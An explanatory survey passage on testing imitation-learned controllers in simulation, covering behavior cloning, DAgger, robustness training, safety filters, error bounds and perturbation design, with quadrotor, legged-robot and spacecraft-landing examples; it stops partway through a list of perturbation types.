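# Testing imitation-learned controllers in simulation under nominal and uncertain conditions

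## Learned controllers and how they are tested in simulation

An imitation-learned controller is a neural network trained to copy an expert. The expert may be a person, such as a driver or the operator of a robot arm, or another program that controls the same machine well but slowly. Researchers have used these networks to drive cars, fly small drones and run power electronics. Before a network controls a real machine, its developers usually run it many times in a simulator. They test it first in the conditions they designed it for, then in worse ones, such as wind, a noisy sensor or a mass that differs from the one they assumed. They often compare several versions, including some with extra training for these worse conditions and some with a second program that checks each action before the machine carries it out.

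### The control loop

Take a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. Many times a second its sensors measure where it is and how it is moving, its controller picks the next rotor commands, the rotors respond, and the next measurement shows the effect. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write one turn of such a loop as an equation. With t for the time step, it is

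x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)).

The state x(t) is the set of numbers that describe the machine at step t, such as the quadrotor's position, velocity and tilt. The action u(t) is what the controller commands, and the disturbance w(t) covers influences that nobody commands, such as a gust. The function f is the physics or, in a simulator, the code that models it. A controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, is a rule π that maps what the system senses to its next action. In the simplest case, u(t) = π(x(t)), but real sensors add noise and miss part of the state, so many controllers have to work from an imperfect measurement instead of x(t). A rollout is one simulated or real run from start to finish.

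When the expert is a program, it is often a model predictive control (MPC) controller. At each step, an MPC controller uses a model of the machine to search for the best short plan from the current state, say the next 20 actions. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the new state at the next step. The engineer defines "best" with a cost function, such as distance from the desired path plus rotor effort, and sets the limits that every plan must respect.

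MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every control step, which can take too long. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (Tagliabue and How, 2023) gives the example of chemical process control, where a state can have 252 components and a plan 140 steps, so the controller must compute more than 35,000 planned values before the next action is due. Much smaller problems can also take too long. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the exact MPC repeatedly exceeded the 1-millisecond control cycle, while a neural network approximation of it ran within that limit.

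A network computes its output with a fixed number of multiplications and additions instead of searching for it, so its running time is short and nearly constant. Engineers generate the training data beforehand, so the expert does not have to run in real time. *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) gives an example from voltage control, where the network took 5.3 microseconds per step and the MPC took 7.2. The difference is modest, but the same small network could also copy a more demanding version of the MPC that could not run in real time.

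People train controllers to imitate human experts because the skill is hard to write down. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that experts know how to demonstrate a task even when they do not know how to program it. One of their early examples is ALVINN, a driving system that Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1980s. Its network took an image of 30 by 32 pixels as input and had a single hidden layer of five units and 30 outputs. This small network steered a test vehicle on real roads.

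### Copying the expert

Behavior cloning is the simplest way to copy the expert. Engineers record pairs of expert states and actions, (x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂), …, and fit a network to them by supervised learning, just as they would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average squared difference between the network's action π(xᵢ) and the expert's action uᵢ. The network never acts during training, so a low training error is evidence that it matches the expert in the states the expert visited, but may be little evidence of how it behaves in other states.

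Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned controller reaches when it acts. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that it arises because each action changes the next state, so a single mistake can carry the learner to a state the expert never met, where another mistake is more likely. A good driver seldom demonstrates how to get back from the edge of the road, and Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, recall that an early self-driving car steered towards the edge and could not recover.

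Laskey and colleagues also split the learner's error into two parts. The first is its average error on the states the expert visits, which behavior cloning minimises. The second is the increase in that average on the states the learner itself visits, which is the covariate shift. Tagliabue and How add that the learner's mistakes are only one cause of the shift. The simulator's physics may also differ from the real machine's, or there may be wind that was absent in training. Even a near-perfect copy of the expert can then reach unfamiliar states, so a good result in still air is weak evidence of how the controller will perform in wind.

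DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses the shift by collecting data in the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues begin as in behavior cloning, by training a first network on expert demonstrations. They then let that network act, record the states it visits, and have the expert label each one with the action it would have taken there. They add these pairs to the dataset, train a new network on all of it, and repeat. At the end they keep the network that did best on validation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents DAgger as behavior cloning with an interactive data-collection loop added. The method needs an expert available throughout training. An MPC program can label states for hours, though slowly. Laskey and colleagues note that labelling is tedious for a person, and that on a real robot a half-trained network may steer into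 dangerous states during data collection.

### Robustness training

Nominal conditions are the simulator settings that the designers assumed, with no added disturbance or error. Under uncertain conditions, the tester varies the starting state, the machine's parameters, the disturbances, the sensing or the scene. Robustness training, which has three common forms, is any change to the data or the training meant to maintain performance under uncertain conditions.

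Domain randomization means training across many simulators whose parameters and disturbances are drawn at random. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) applied it to images, rendering scenes with random, unrealistic textures in the hope that a network trained on enough variety would handle real images as one more variation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) randomized the physics for a robot arm that pushes a puck across a table. The 95 random parameters included the mass of each arm segment, the friction of the puck, the height of the table and the noise on the sensors. The masses stayed fixed through a rollout, while the sensor noise changed at every step. Peng and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward,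 but the idea also applies to imitation learning, where the simulator disturbs the machine while the expert demonstrates.

Noise injection disturbs the expert's own actions. The machine does something slightly different from what the expert commands, and the expert has to correct the result, so the recordings contain recoveries. The amount of noise must be chosen carefully. Laskey and colleagues want it to resemble the errors that the finished learner will make, but nobody knows those errors until training is over. Their method, DART, therefore repeats a cycle of training a provisional network, measuring how far that network's actions differ from the expert's, resetting the noise to match, and collecting more demonstrations.

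Data augmentation creates extra training pairs from existing demonstrations. Tagliabue and How use an expert called robust tube MPC, which plans a path and computes a tube around it. A simple correction rule keeps the vehicle inside the tube as long as disturbances stay within bounds fixed in advance. The rule also gives the right action for any state x in the tube without a new optimisation. That action is the planned action plus K(x − x̄), where x̄ is the planned state and K is a fixed matrix. The extra states can be the corners or the face centres of a box around the tube. For a state of eight numbers, that gives 256 or 16 extra pairs at every time step. With these pairs, a demonstration recorded in still air can prepare a network for wind, provided the wind bounds were chosen sensibly.

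### Safety filters

A safety filter, or safety wrapper, works at run time and doesn't change the learned controller. It takes the controller's proposed action, predicts whether that action would lead the system to violate a safety limit, and if so substitutes another, usually the closest one that keeps the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that does this for a human pilot. In 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft's ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The filter needs no knowledge of how the pilot or the network makes decisions, which is much of its appeal for neural networks.

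A filter has to keep the system in states from which it can still remain safe, which takes more than checking that the present state is safe. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid a crash. Some filters compute the set of allowable states in advance. Others use a control barrier function, which is non-negative on the safe states, and limit how fast it can decrease. A predictive safety filter looks at each step for a backup plan that ends somewhere safe. This means solving an optimisation at every control step, which copying an MPC was supposed to avoid. All of these filters rely on a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs too much from that model.

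### What a Monte Carlo trial estimates

A Monte Carlo trial is a set of rollouts with randomly drawn conditions. Let c stand for everything that the tester varies, such as the start, the mass, the wind and the sensor noise, and let D be the probability distribution from which the computer draws c. The trial estimates

p = P(rollout is safe), with c drawn from D.

The tester estimates p, the probability that a rollout is safe, by running n rollouts, scoring each one 1 if it violates no safety limit and 0 if it does, and averaging the scores. This average is the safety rate. If 188 of 200 rollouts are safe, it is 0.94. The success rate is calculated the same way, but a rollout scores 1 if it completes the task. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses the failure probability, 1 − p, instead. The estimate can differ from the true p because the rollouts are a random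 sample, and a confidence interval indicates how large the difference is likely to be.

The probability p that a controller is safe in a rollout depends on D, the distribution of test conditions. Suppose one quadrotor controller is safe in every wind up to 6 metres per second and always crashes in anything stronger, while another crashes in one in ten rollouts, whatever the wind. If D spreads wind speeds evenly from 0 to 6 metres per second, the first controller has p = 1 and the second has p = 0.9. If D instead spreads them evenly from 0 to 12, the first falls to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.9, so the ranking reverses even though neither controller has changed. A report that a controller is "94% safe in simulation" is therefore incomplete without the distribution.

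*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) builds this dependence into its method. It uses a detailed simulator to calculate how the safety of a two-armed robot handling a box changes with the assumed distribution of the environment's parameters, and it offers no absolute guarantee. Testers build such a distribution from expert knowledge or data, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). The survey distinguishes estimating the probability of failure from falsification, the search for any disturbance that makes the system fail. Falsification can find a gust of wind that causes a failure in a few runs, but it doesn't estimate how often such gusts occur.

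The tester also has to choose the distribution D before looking at results. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) treat each rollout as an independent success or failure with the same unknown success probability p, and they ask testers to write down the number of rollouts and the rule for choosing starts in advance. Stopping once enough rollouts have succeeded breaks this assumption. So does testing a camera-based robot as the sun sets, because the last rollouts come from a different distribution than the first.

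### The two-by-two comparison

A developer can train an imitation-learned controller for robustness, add a safety filter, do both or do neither. The standard comparison tests all four versions, first under nominal conditions and then under uncertain ones.

| | No safety filter | With safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| **No robustness training** | Plain copy: nominal, then uncertain | Filtered copy: nominal, then uncertain |
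| **With robustness training** | Robust copy: nominal, then uncertain | Robust, filtered copy: nominal, then uncertain |

Suppose a quadrotor must fly a figure of eight inside a netted hall. The expert is an MPC controller. The plain copy is trained by behavior cloning on the expert's flights in still air, and the robust copy learns from flights in which the simulator adds random wind. Two of the four versions also have a filter, which replaces any command that would carry the drone into the net. In the nominal runs, the air is still and the mass is correct. In the uncertain runs, the simulator draws the wind speed, wind direction, battery weight and starting position from a distribution that the testers wrote down beforehand and use for all four versions. A rollout succeeds if the drone completes the figure within, say, 30 centimetres of the path, and it is safe if the drone never touches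 the net. The comparison takes 500 rollouts for each version in each set of conditions, or 4,000 in total.

If the testers ran only the plain copy and the robust, filtered one, they could not tell which addition had made the difference. The full table also shows whether a filter still helps once the network has learned to handle wind. The runs in still air show whether the additions reduce performance in normal conditions, since a filter can override harmless commands, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the performance lost to domain randomization is hard to predict. The safety and success rates are both needed because a drone that never takes off has a perfect safety rate but a success rate of zero. Flying the MPC expert through the same winds is also useful, and a simulator allows this however slow the expert is, because simulated time can be paused while the expert computes. If the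 expert also hits the net, poor imitation does not fully explain the learned controller's collisions.

Real experiments often vary the filter alongside a factor other than robustness training. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) tests two controllers for a robot hand, each with and without a filter, on four objects and at six wrist orientations. The two controllers differ in what they sense, so the experiment can separate the filter's effect from the sensor's, but it does not test robustness training.

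Evidence on such comparisons comes from several kinds of work. Theorists derive bounds on how far a copy can deviate from its expert. Simulation experiments supply some or all of the table's entries for particular machines. Perturbation benchmarks test camera-based robot controllers on standard sets of altered scenes. Paired hardware trials run the same controller in the simulator and on the real machine to measure the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between the two results. Records of deployed vehicles cover what happened on public roads, under conditions that nobody sampled from a distribution.

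## What theory predicts about copying errors, robustness training and safety filters

Suppose a network chooses a different action from its expert in 1% of the states the expert visits, and a rollout lasts 100 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the network would make about one mistake per rollout. Because of covariate shift, though, one mistake can lead to more. In the worst case, the network never recovers and makes a mistake at every later step.

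### Bounds that count mistakes

Ross and Bagnell turned this worst case into a bound in 2010. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the copy's action differs from the expert's in a state from the expert's own rollouts. The first mistake comes at step t with probability at most ε, and it can spoil at most the T − t + 1 steps that are left. Adding this up over all t gives

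ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

The copy's expected total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a more general bound, TεB, where Tε is the expected number of mistakes and B is the largest possible cost of the rest of a rollout. Setting B = T gives T²ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound T²ε is 100, the cost of a rollout in which every step fails, so it rules nothing out. The sum before the last inequality gives a tighter bound of 50.5. A copy that errs with probability 1% at each step and never recovers has an expected cost of about 37.

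DAgger also trains on states that the learner reaches, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved a bound of order Tε for it. Their ε is the error of the best network on all the states collected over the rounds, and the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to T. They also assume that if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over, the total cost rises by at most u. The bound is then uTε, plus a term that shrinks with further rounds. With u = 1 and the same T and ε, uTε is 1 instead of 100. If a single mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The comparison also slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because an ε of 0.01 is harder to reach when the network has to match the expert in many more kinds of state.

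### Continuous actions

These bounds treat an action as either the same as the expert's or different. That suits chess moves, but a network that outputs a rotor thrust will almost never match the expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n noiseless samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the function, but its probability of being exactly right is zero, so ε = 1 and the bounds are useless. With continuous actions, what matters is how large the errors are and whether the control loop shrinks or magnifies them.

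Suppose a machine's deviation x from its planned path follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t). The expert applies u = −0.4x, so each step halves the deviation. If a copy of the expert always applies an action that is 0.05 too large, the deviation follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.05 and settles at 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1, however long the rollout lasts.

A second copy learned from an expert that always stayed very close to the path. It has the right action at x = 0 but the wrong response to a deviation, u = +0.15x. Its training error is close to zero. In use, however, every step multiplies the deviation by 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05, so over 50 steps an initial deviation of 0.1 grows about 11-fold, to about 1.15.

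The first copy illustrates a general result from Simchowitz and colleagues. If the copy keeps the loop stable, so that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per step, its extra cost is at most a constant times its total training error. The constant contains the same 1/(1 − ρ) and does not grow with T. However, a learner who doesn't know the machine's dynamics cannot check whether the copy will keep the loop stable.

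They also prove that this ignorance leads to large errors on some machines. The machines in their first theorem settle down by themselves when left alone, the experts keep them stable, and everything is smooth. Even so, for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a "simple" controller (a smooth one that uses only the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of noise), there is at least one machine on which the controller does badly. Its error in use over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 131. For machines that are unstable without control, the factor is 2^T, and the result covers every algorithm that uses only the expert's recordings, even if its controller isn't simple.

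The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert, whose recordings look identical. The recordings contain no deviations in one direction, so the learner has to choose a response a for that direction without evidence. If it copies the expert everywhere else, a deviation in that direction is multiplied at each step by 1 + μ + a on one machine and −(1 − μ/4) + a on the other, where μ is a fixed positive number. These factors differ by 2 + 3μ/4, which is more than 2, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1, and at least one machine becomes unstable whatever a is. A learner that did nothing would keep both machines stable, but it would not copy the expert.

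When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a system built this way, validation loss fell during training while rollout error rose. Random actions did better than every learned controller because the system settles by itself. The theorem covers worst cases and does not establish how many real systems resemble them.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, show how two common practices avoid these results. The first is action chunking, in which the network outputs a sequence of actions and the machine carries out several of them before the network receives the state again. If the machine is stable without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the training error, and this bound does not grow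 with T. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically in the constants that describe the system.

For example, suppose the second copy above computes its chunk with a wrong model of the machine, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t). In that model, the copy's response of +0.15x still multiplies the deviation by 0.65 at each step, so the actions in the chunk shrink quickly (0.15x, 0.0975x and so on). On the real machine, ten such actions without new feedback leave 55% of the initial deviation, whereas ten steps with feedback each time multiply it by 1.63. A chunk of three actions is slightly too short to shrink the deviation, but a chunk of four is long enough.

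The theorem's guarantee depends on how many actions are carried out before the network predicts again, so it does not cover a network that predicts ten actions but applies only one. Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions that the network commands, but a quadrotor whose network commands the rotors directly does not. The analysis also assumes no random disturbances, and during a long chunk the network cannot respond to a gust until it next observes the state.

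For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues use noise injection, which adds noise to the expert's actions during data collection but records the actions without it. The 2^T result applies to learners that see only undisturbed expert rollouts, so changing the data can avoid it. The noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where the loop magnifies errors most, which is where the copy most needs examples of the expert's corrections. DART readjusts its noise over several rounds, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed noise level and a single round of data collection are enough if the dynamics and the expert are smooth and the expert keeps the loop stable.

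Some of the training data should be free of noise. In a nonlinear system, noise shifts the average trajectory, so an imitation-learned controller trained only on noisy rollouts can keep an error of order σ⁴, where σ is the noise level, however many rollouts are used.

### Disturbances and the tube

So far the machine has behaved in use as it did in training. To allow for wind and model error, Tagliabue and How split the loss in deployment into two parts:

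L(real) = L(sim) + [L(real) − L(sim)].

The imitation loss L is the average squared difference between the copy's actions and the expert's, in the states that the copy visits. L(sim) is this loss in the simulator, and the bracketed term is the shift due to transfer. The equation holds for any copy because L(sim) cancels. Training in the simulator can push L(sim) close to zero and still leave the bracketed term large.

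Domain randomization samples many disturbances to try to shrink the bracket. Tagliabue and How instead use their tube, the region around the planned path that the state cannot leave under bounded disturbances. With the expert's rule, the deviation in the scalar example follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). If |w| never exceeds 0.05, the tube is the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, because even from the edge, the worst disturbance leads to a deviation of at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. If there is a wall at a distance of 1, the planned path must stay at least 0.1 away from it to leave room for this deviation. The planner also reserves some control effort for corrections.

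Training doesn't require the probability of each gust, because the tube already contains every state that the permitted gusts can produce under the expert's control. In the example, labelling the two edges of the tube pairs a deviation of +0.1 with a correction of −0.04, and a deviation of −0.1 with a correction of +0.04. A network that fits both pairs cannot have the faulty response of +0.15x.

However, the guarantee applies to the expert. A copy's errors act as a further disturbance, and Tagliabue and How include them in the disturbances that w has to cover. If the wind alone can reach the full 0.05 and the copy adds errors of up to 0.02, the tube has to widen from 0.1 to 0.07/0.5 = 0.14.

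### The barrier condition under model error

A safety filter based on a control barrier function h allows an action only if

h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(k),

where k counts the steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Positive values of h are safe. If h starts at or above zero, it can shrink towards zero but never cross it, because h(k) ≥ (1 − γ)^k h(0). A larger γ lets the machine approach the limit faster.

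The filter predicts h(k+1) with a model. If the real value can be up to d lower than the prediction, the filter ensures only that h(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ)h(k) − d, and the guaranteed floor on h falls from 0 to −d/γ. With γ = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the floor is −0.5. If h is a quadrotor's distance from the net in metres, the quadrotor could fly up to half a metre past the net without violating the guarantee. If the error is always at its worst and the controller always lets h fall as far as the filter allows, a quadrotor that starts one metre away passes the net at the fifth step, as h goes from 1 to 0.7, 0.46, 0.27, 0.11 and −0.01. The floor holds only if the filter can still find a permitted action once h is negative.

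The remedy is to require the predicted h(k+1) to be at least (1 − γ)h(k) + d. The real value then satisfies the original condition, and the floor returns to zero. However, this tighter condition makes the filter more cautious. If the model is exact, the filter stops the drone from settling closer to the net than d/γ, which is again half a metre. The drone then couldn't hold a path 30 centimetres from the net, although the original filter would allow it. Near the limit, there may also be no action strong enough to meet the tighter condition.

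### When a copy inherits its expert's safety

If the expert already respects a tightened condition, a good enough copy may be safe without a filter of its own. In *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) work out how good the copy must be. They use the continuous-time barrier condition, in which the rate of change of h must be at least −α(h) for an increasing function α with α(0) = 0. Their expert adds safety margins to this condition, including one of strength φ against errors in the action.

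The copy has to meet three conditions. The training data must include a state within a distance r₁ of every point on the boundary of the safe set. At those training states, the copy's action must differ from the expert's by at most M. Near the boundary, a small change in the state must produce only a small change in the copy's action, at most L times as large. If the expert's margins are also wide enough, the copy keeps the system in a slightly enlarged safe set. For α(h) = h the floor is

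h ≥ −(Lr + M)²/(2φ),

where r is r₁ plus the width of the zone around the boundary in which the conditions hold. With L = 10, r = 0.02, M = 0.1 and φ = 2, the floor is −0.0225. Denser data, a smoother network, a closer fit and a more cautious expert all raise it.

The result holds even if the copy strays from the expert's path. A trajectory can leave the safe set only by passing near its boundary, where the copy was trained on examples of the expert steering back. Covering the boundary with examples is practical for the two simulated systems that Cosner and colleagues tested, a pendulum with two state variables and a simplified car with three, both controlled from camera images. But for a machine with eight state variables, the boundary has seven dimensions, and a grid with ten points along each contains ten million states.

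The learned controllers stayed safe in both simulations, where the lowest values of h were 0.028 and 0.030. For the car, Cosner and colleagues chose margins that were probably much smaller than the theorem requires, because the constants are hard to estimate and would make the expert too conservative. These runs therefore support the approach, but its guarantee does not cover them. The theorem also assumes that the same state always produces the same image, so it does not cover changes in lighting.

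### A guarantee in two layers

Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, handle copying errors and disturbances separately, in an architecture called DRIP. The upper layer is a copy trained with a loss that penalises differences from the expert's actions and from their derivatives with respect to the state. In the scalar example, the derivative term would penalise the response of +0.15x even if all the data lay at x = 0. The lower layer needs no training. It compares the predicted state with the measured state, uses the difference to estimate effects missing from the model, and adds a smoothed correction to the copy's command.

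The measure is the largest average distance, over the course of a rollout, between the real machine and the expert on the nominal model. By the triangle inequality, this is at most the distance due to copying plus the distance due to disturbances and model error. The bound on the first part shrinks roughly as (log n)/n with the number of demonstrations n. The bound on the second part does not depend on n, so beyond some point more demonstrations lower the total bound only slightly.

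The assumptions are strong. The unknown parts of the dynamics must grow no faster than known limits, and the engineer must know exactly how commands enter the system. Under the expert, any two trajectories of the nominal model must approach each other at a known exponential rate. Both the expert and the copy must be smooth, with known constants. As it stands, the combined bound also limits the distance from the expert's runs only for the starting states in the training set, not across the whole distribution they were drawn from.

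Gahlawat and colleagues tested the architecture on a simulated system with four state variables, using 20 training trajectories. The copy alone tracked the expert on the nominal system but became unstable when they added the uncertainties. With the lower layer, the gap stayed bounded over 100 trajectories.

### Randomized simulators that share an error

Domain randomization has no comparable guarantee, even when every simulator is very close to reality. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example from reinforcement learning. A controller starts by choosing action A or action B. Either action leads by chance to a state that gives both reward and safety cost at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. The controller should maximize its reward while keeping its expected safety cost within a budget.

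For example, with an error of 0.1, A leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 in every simulator but 0.7 in reality, and B does so with probability 0.5 in every simulator but 0.6 in reality. The budget allows a probability of at most 0.6. Training therefore selects A, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation, but in reality A breaks the limit and only B is safe. The same construction works for any smaller error. Weighting the simulators differently makes no difference, because they are all wrong in the same direction.

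The guarantee fails here, but the violation shrinks with the error, so the failure need not be disastrous. A long task can magnify the violation, though, because the penalized state adds to it at every step. An imitation-learned controller would choose A only if its expert did, which could happen if engineers had tuned the expert in the same simulators.

As and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the safety cost wherever the randomized simulators' predictions of the next state differ. Their proof assumes that reality lies close to the simulated range and that the predictions have some spread. If all the simulators leave out the same effect and make the same wrong prediction, the penalty is too small.

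### Predictions that experiments can test

1. Two copies with the same validation loss can behave very differently in rollouts. The difference should show in how the deviation from the expert depends on rollout length: it levels off if the copy keeps the loop stable and grows exponentially if it does not.
2. Action chunking should help most on machines that are stable without feedback, such as arms with low-level position control, and lose its advantage when disturbances arrive in the middle of a chunk. On unstable machines, noisy demonstrations or DAgger should help more.
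3. A controller trained on a tube should hold up until disturbances exceed the bound that its designers assumed. Tests that stop at that bound will miss the decline.
4. The worst violations under a barrier filter should deepen as the error in its model grows. Tightening the condition should reduce them, at the cost of more interventions in nominal runs.
5. More demonstrations should improve nominal results more than results under disturbances.
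6. Domain randomization should protect against errors that vary between the training simulators and much less against errors common to all of them. A tester can check this by leaving one effect, such as a delay in the motors, out of every training simulator and adding it in the test.

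## Choosing what to perturb and what to measure

To check predictions like these in a simulator, a tester has to decide which conditions to vary, how far to vary them and how to score each rollout. Any of these decisions can change which controller ranks highest.

### Six kinds of perturbation

Perturbing the initial state means starting the machine in a different state from the planned one. A real drone may leave its launcher at a tilt, and a spacecraft begins its landing with whatever position and velocity its last burn produced. The error is added only at the start, and the rest of the rollout shows whether the controller recovers.

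Physical parameters include mass, centre of mass, inertia and friction. Varying them simulates changes in payload between runs, worn parts and inexact measurements. The parameters usually stay fixed during a rollout, though a spacecraft gets lighter as it burns fuel.

A test needs to specify how external forces, such as wind and drag on a quadrotor, vary over time as well as how strong they are. A controller that can compensate for a steady wind of 5 metres per second may still lose control in gusts with the same average speed.

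Actuator errors are differences between the command and what the machine does. For example, a motor may weaken as its battery drains, an engine may fail to fire, or a command may take effect late. Delay deserves its own test because it can make a stable controller unstable. In the earlier scalar example, the expert halves the deviation at every step. If its measurement is one step old, the deviation overshoots zero but still dies out. With a delay of four steps, the deviation swings back and forth and slowly grows.

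Sensor errors can be noise, which changes from step to step, or bias, which stays the same. Suppose the expert's sensor always reads 0.1 too high. The machine then settles at a deviation of −0.08. If the error is instead an independent random number at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the deviation averages zero and its standard deviation is only about 0.046. A test with noise alone would therefore miss most of the harm a badly calibrated sensor can do. Many real errors last for seconds or minutes before they change, so the tester also has to choose how long each one lasts.

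Scene changes matter for controllers that use cameras because they can greatly change the network's input even when the physics stays the same. They include new lighting, a shifted camera, unfamiliar objects and, for robots that take written instructions, new wording.

### Random draws, grids and worst cases

Random draws from the test distribution D barely test rare combinations of conditions. If strong wind and a nearly empty battery each occur independently in 1% of rollouts, only about one in 20 tests of 500 rollouts will include a rollout with both.

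A tester can use a grid to cover such combinations deliberately and find where failures begin. The number of rollouts grows quickly with the number of parameters, and five values for each of six parameters require 15,625 rollouts. The share of grid points that fail is a failure probability only if the tester weights each point by how likely it is.

Falsification searches for the worst cases directly. Setting every parameter to its extreme takes less computation, but it can miss the worst case, because the worst value can lie inside the range. For example, moderate gusts at a machine's natural sway frequency may do more damage than stronger gusts at another frequency.

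### Choosing the range

Ideally, the range of each perturbation comes from data about the real system, such as wind records or a list of payloads, but engineers often set it by judgement.

The range of conditions used in training also affects what a test measures. Suppose a quadrotor controller was trained in winds of up to 6 metres per second. Tests between 0 and 6 measure how well the network learned its training conditions, while tests at 7, 8 and 9 measure how well it extrapolates. A single average over 0 to 9 would mix the two and could hide a sharp drop in performance just above 6. For a cloned controller, the range of states in the demonstrations matters as much as the range of simulator parameters.

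If the training and test ranges are both wrong in the same way, neither test will reveal the problem. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. If the simulated payloads are heavier than the real one, the robot can learn to hold its body too high and tip over. If they are too light, it can learn to crouch, so that its feet collide and its joints wear. If the simulated friction is too high, it learns to rely on grip that the real floor lacks, and it slips and falls.

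In all three cases the robot still walks in simulation, so its return, the total reward that reinforcement learning maximises, does not reveal the failure. Danesh and colleagues describe and illustrate these failures but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown. Their controllers learned by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, though a clone could inherit the same faults from its expert.

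To address this, they check the range against recordings from the real robot. They train two critics, networks that predict future reward, to agree within the current training range and disagree just outside it. For ANYmal-D, they recorded 10 real runs of a controller known to be safe and measured how much the critics disagreed about them. With simulated payload changes of ±1 kilogram, the disagreement was above the threshold, although the simulated robot walked stably. After they widened the range to ±3 kilograms and trained further, the disagreement fell below the threshold. The robot then completed every 60-second trial carrying a 3-kilogram payload on three kinds of floor.

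That payload lay at the edge of the new range, so the trials tested fit rather than extrapolation. Danesh and colleagues also note that low disagreement does not prove the range is right, because the critics can agree by coincidence. Their method widens one parameter at a time, so it can miss failures that occur only when two errors combine, such as a heavy payload on a slippery floor.

### A worked example: landing on Psyche and comet 67P

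In *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*, Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) tested both methods on four simulated spacecraft tasks, two of which were landings on the asteroid Psyche and comet 67P. Small networks with three hidden layers of 32 units turned the spacecraft's position, velocity and mass into a thrust command.

The cloned controller's expert was a numerical solver that finds fuel-saving paths. Holt and colleagues started from one solution per landing and generated 350,000 nearby optimal paths for Psyche and 240,000 for 67P, with 100 training pairs from each path. The reinforcement-learned controller had no expert and trained from random starting states, with random variation in its actions.

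In the nominal runs, every controller started from the planned state. The table gives each controller's mass on arrival relative to the solver's, and its position and velocity errors. A landing counts only if both errors are within their limits.

| Landing and limits | Controller | Arrival mass | Position error | Velocity error | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche: 2,000 m, 25 m/s | Solver | – | 1,773 m | 24.5 m/s | 0.78 h |
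| | Cloned | −0.22% | 1,431 m | 22.7 m/s | 0.79 h |
| | Reinforcement-learned | −1.48% | 1,168 m | 20.9 m/s | 0.60 h |
| 67P: 5 m, 0.05 m/s | Solver | – | 5 m | 0.023 m/s | 15.7 h |
| | Cloned | +0.016% | 102 m | 0.119 m/s | 15.5 h |
| | Reinforcement-learned | +0.035% | 5 m | 0.016 m/s | 11.6 h |

On Psyche, both networks landed within the limits, but the clone used less fuel. The difference looks small in the percentages because most of the arrival mass is spacecraft. The solver burned 13.9 kilograms of fuel, the clone 14.6, and the reinforcement-learned controller 18.9, which is 36% more than the solver.

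On comet 67P, the clone missed both limits even without perturbations. The solver had also found only a local optimum, a path that circles the comet one and a half times in the comet's rotating frame. Reinforcement learning found a path that makes half a turn and uses about a sixth less fuel. Because the clone learned from the solver's paths, it had no examples of this shorter one.

Holt and colleagues then added four kinds of error:

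- Initial-condition errors are uniform random offsets to the starting position and velocity, plus an error in the starting mass.
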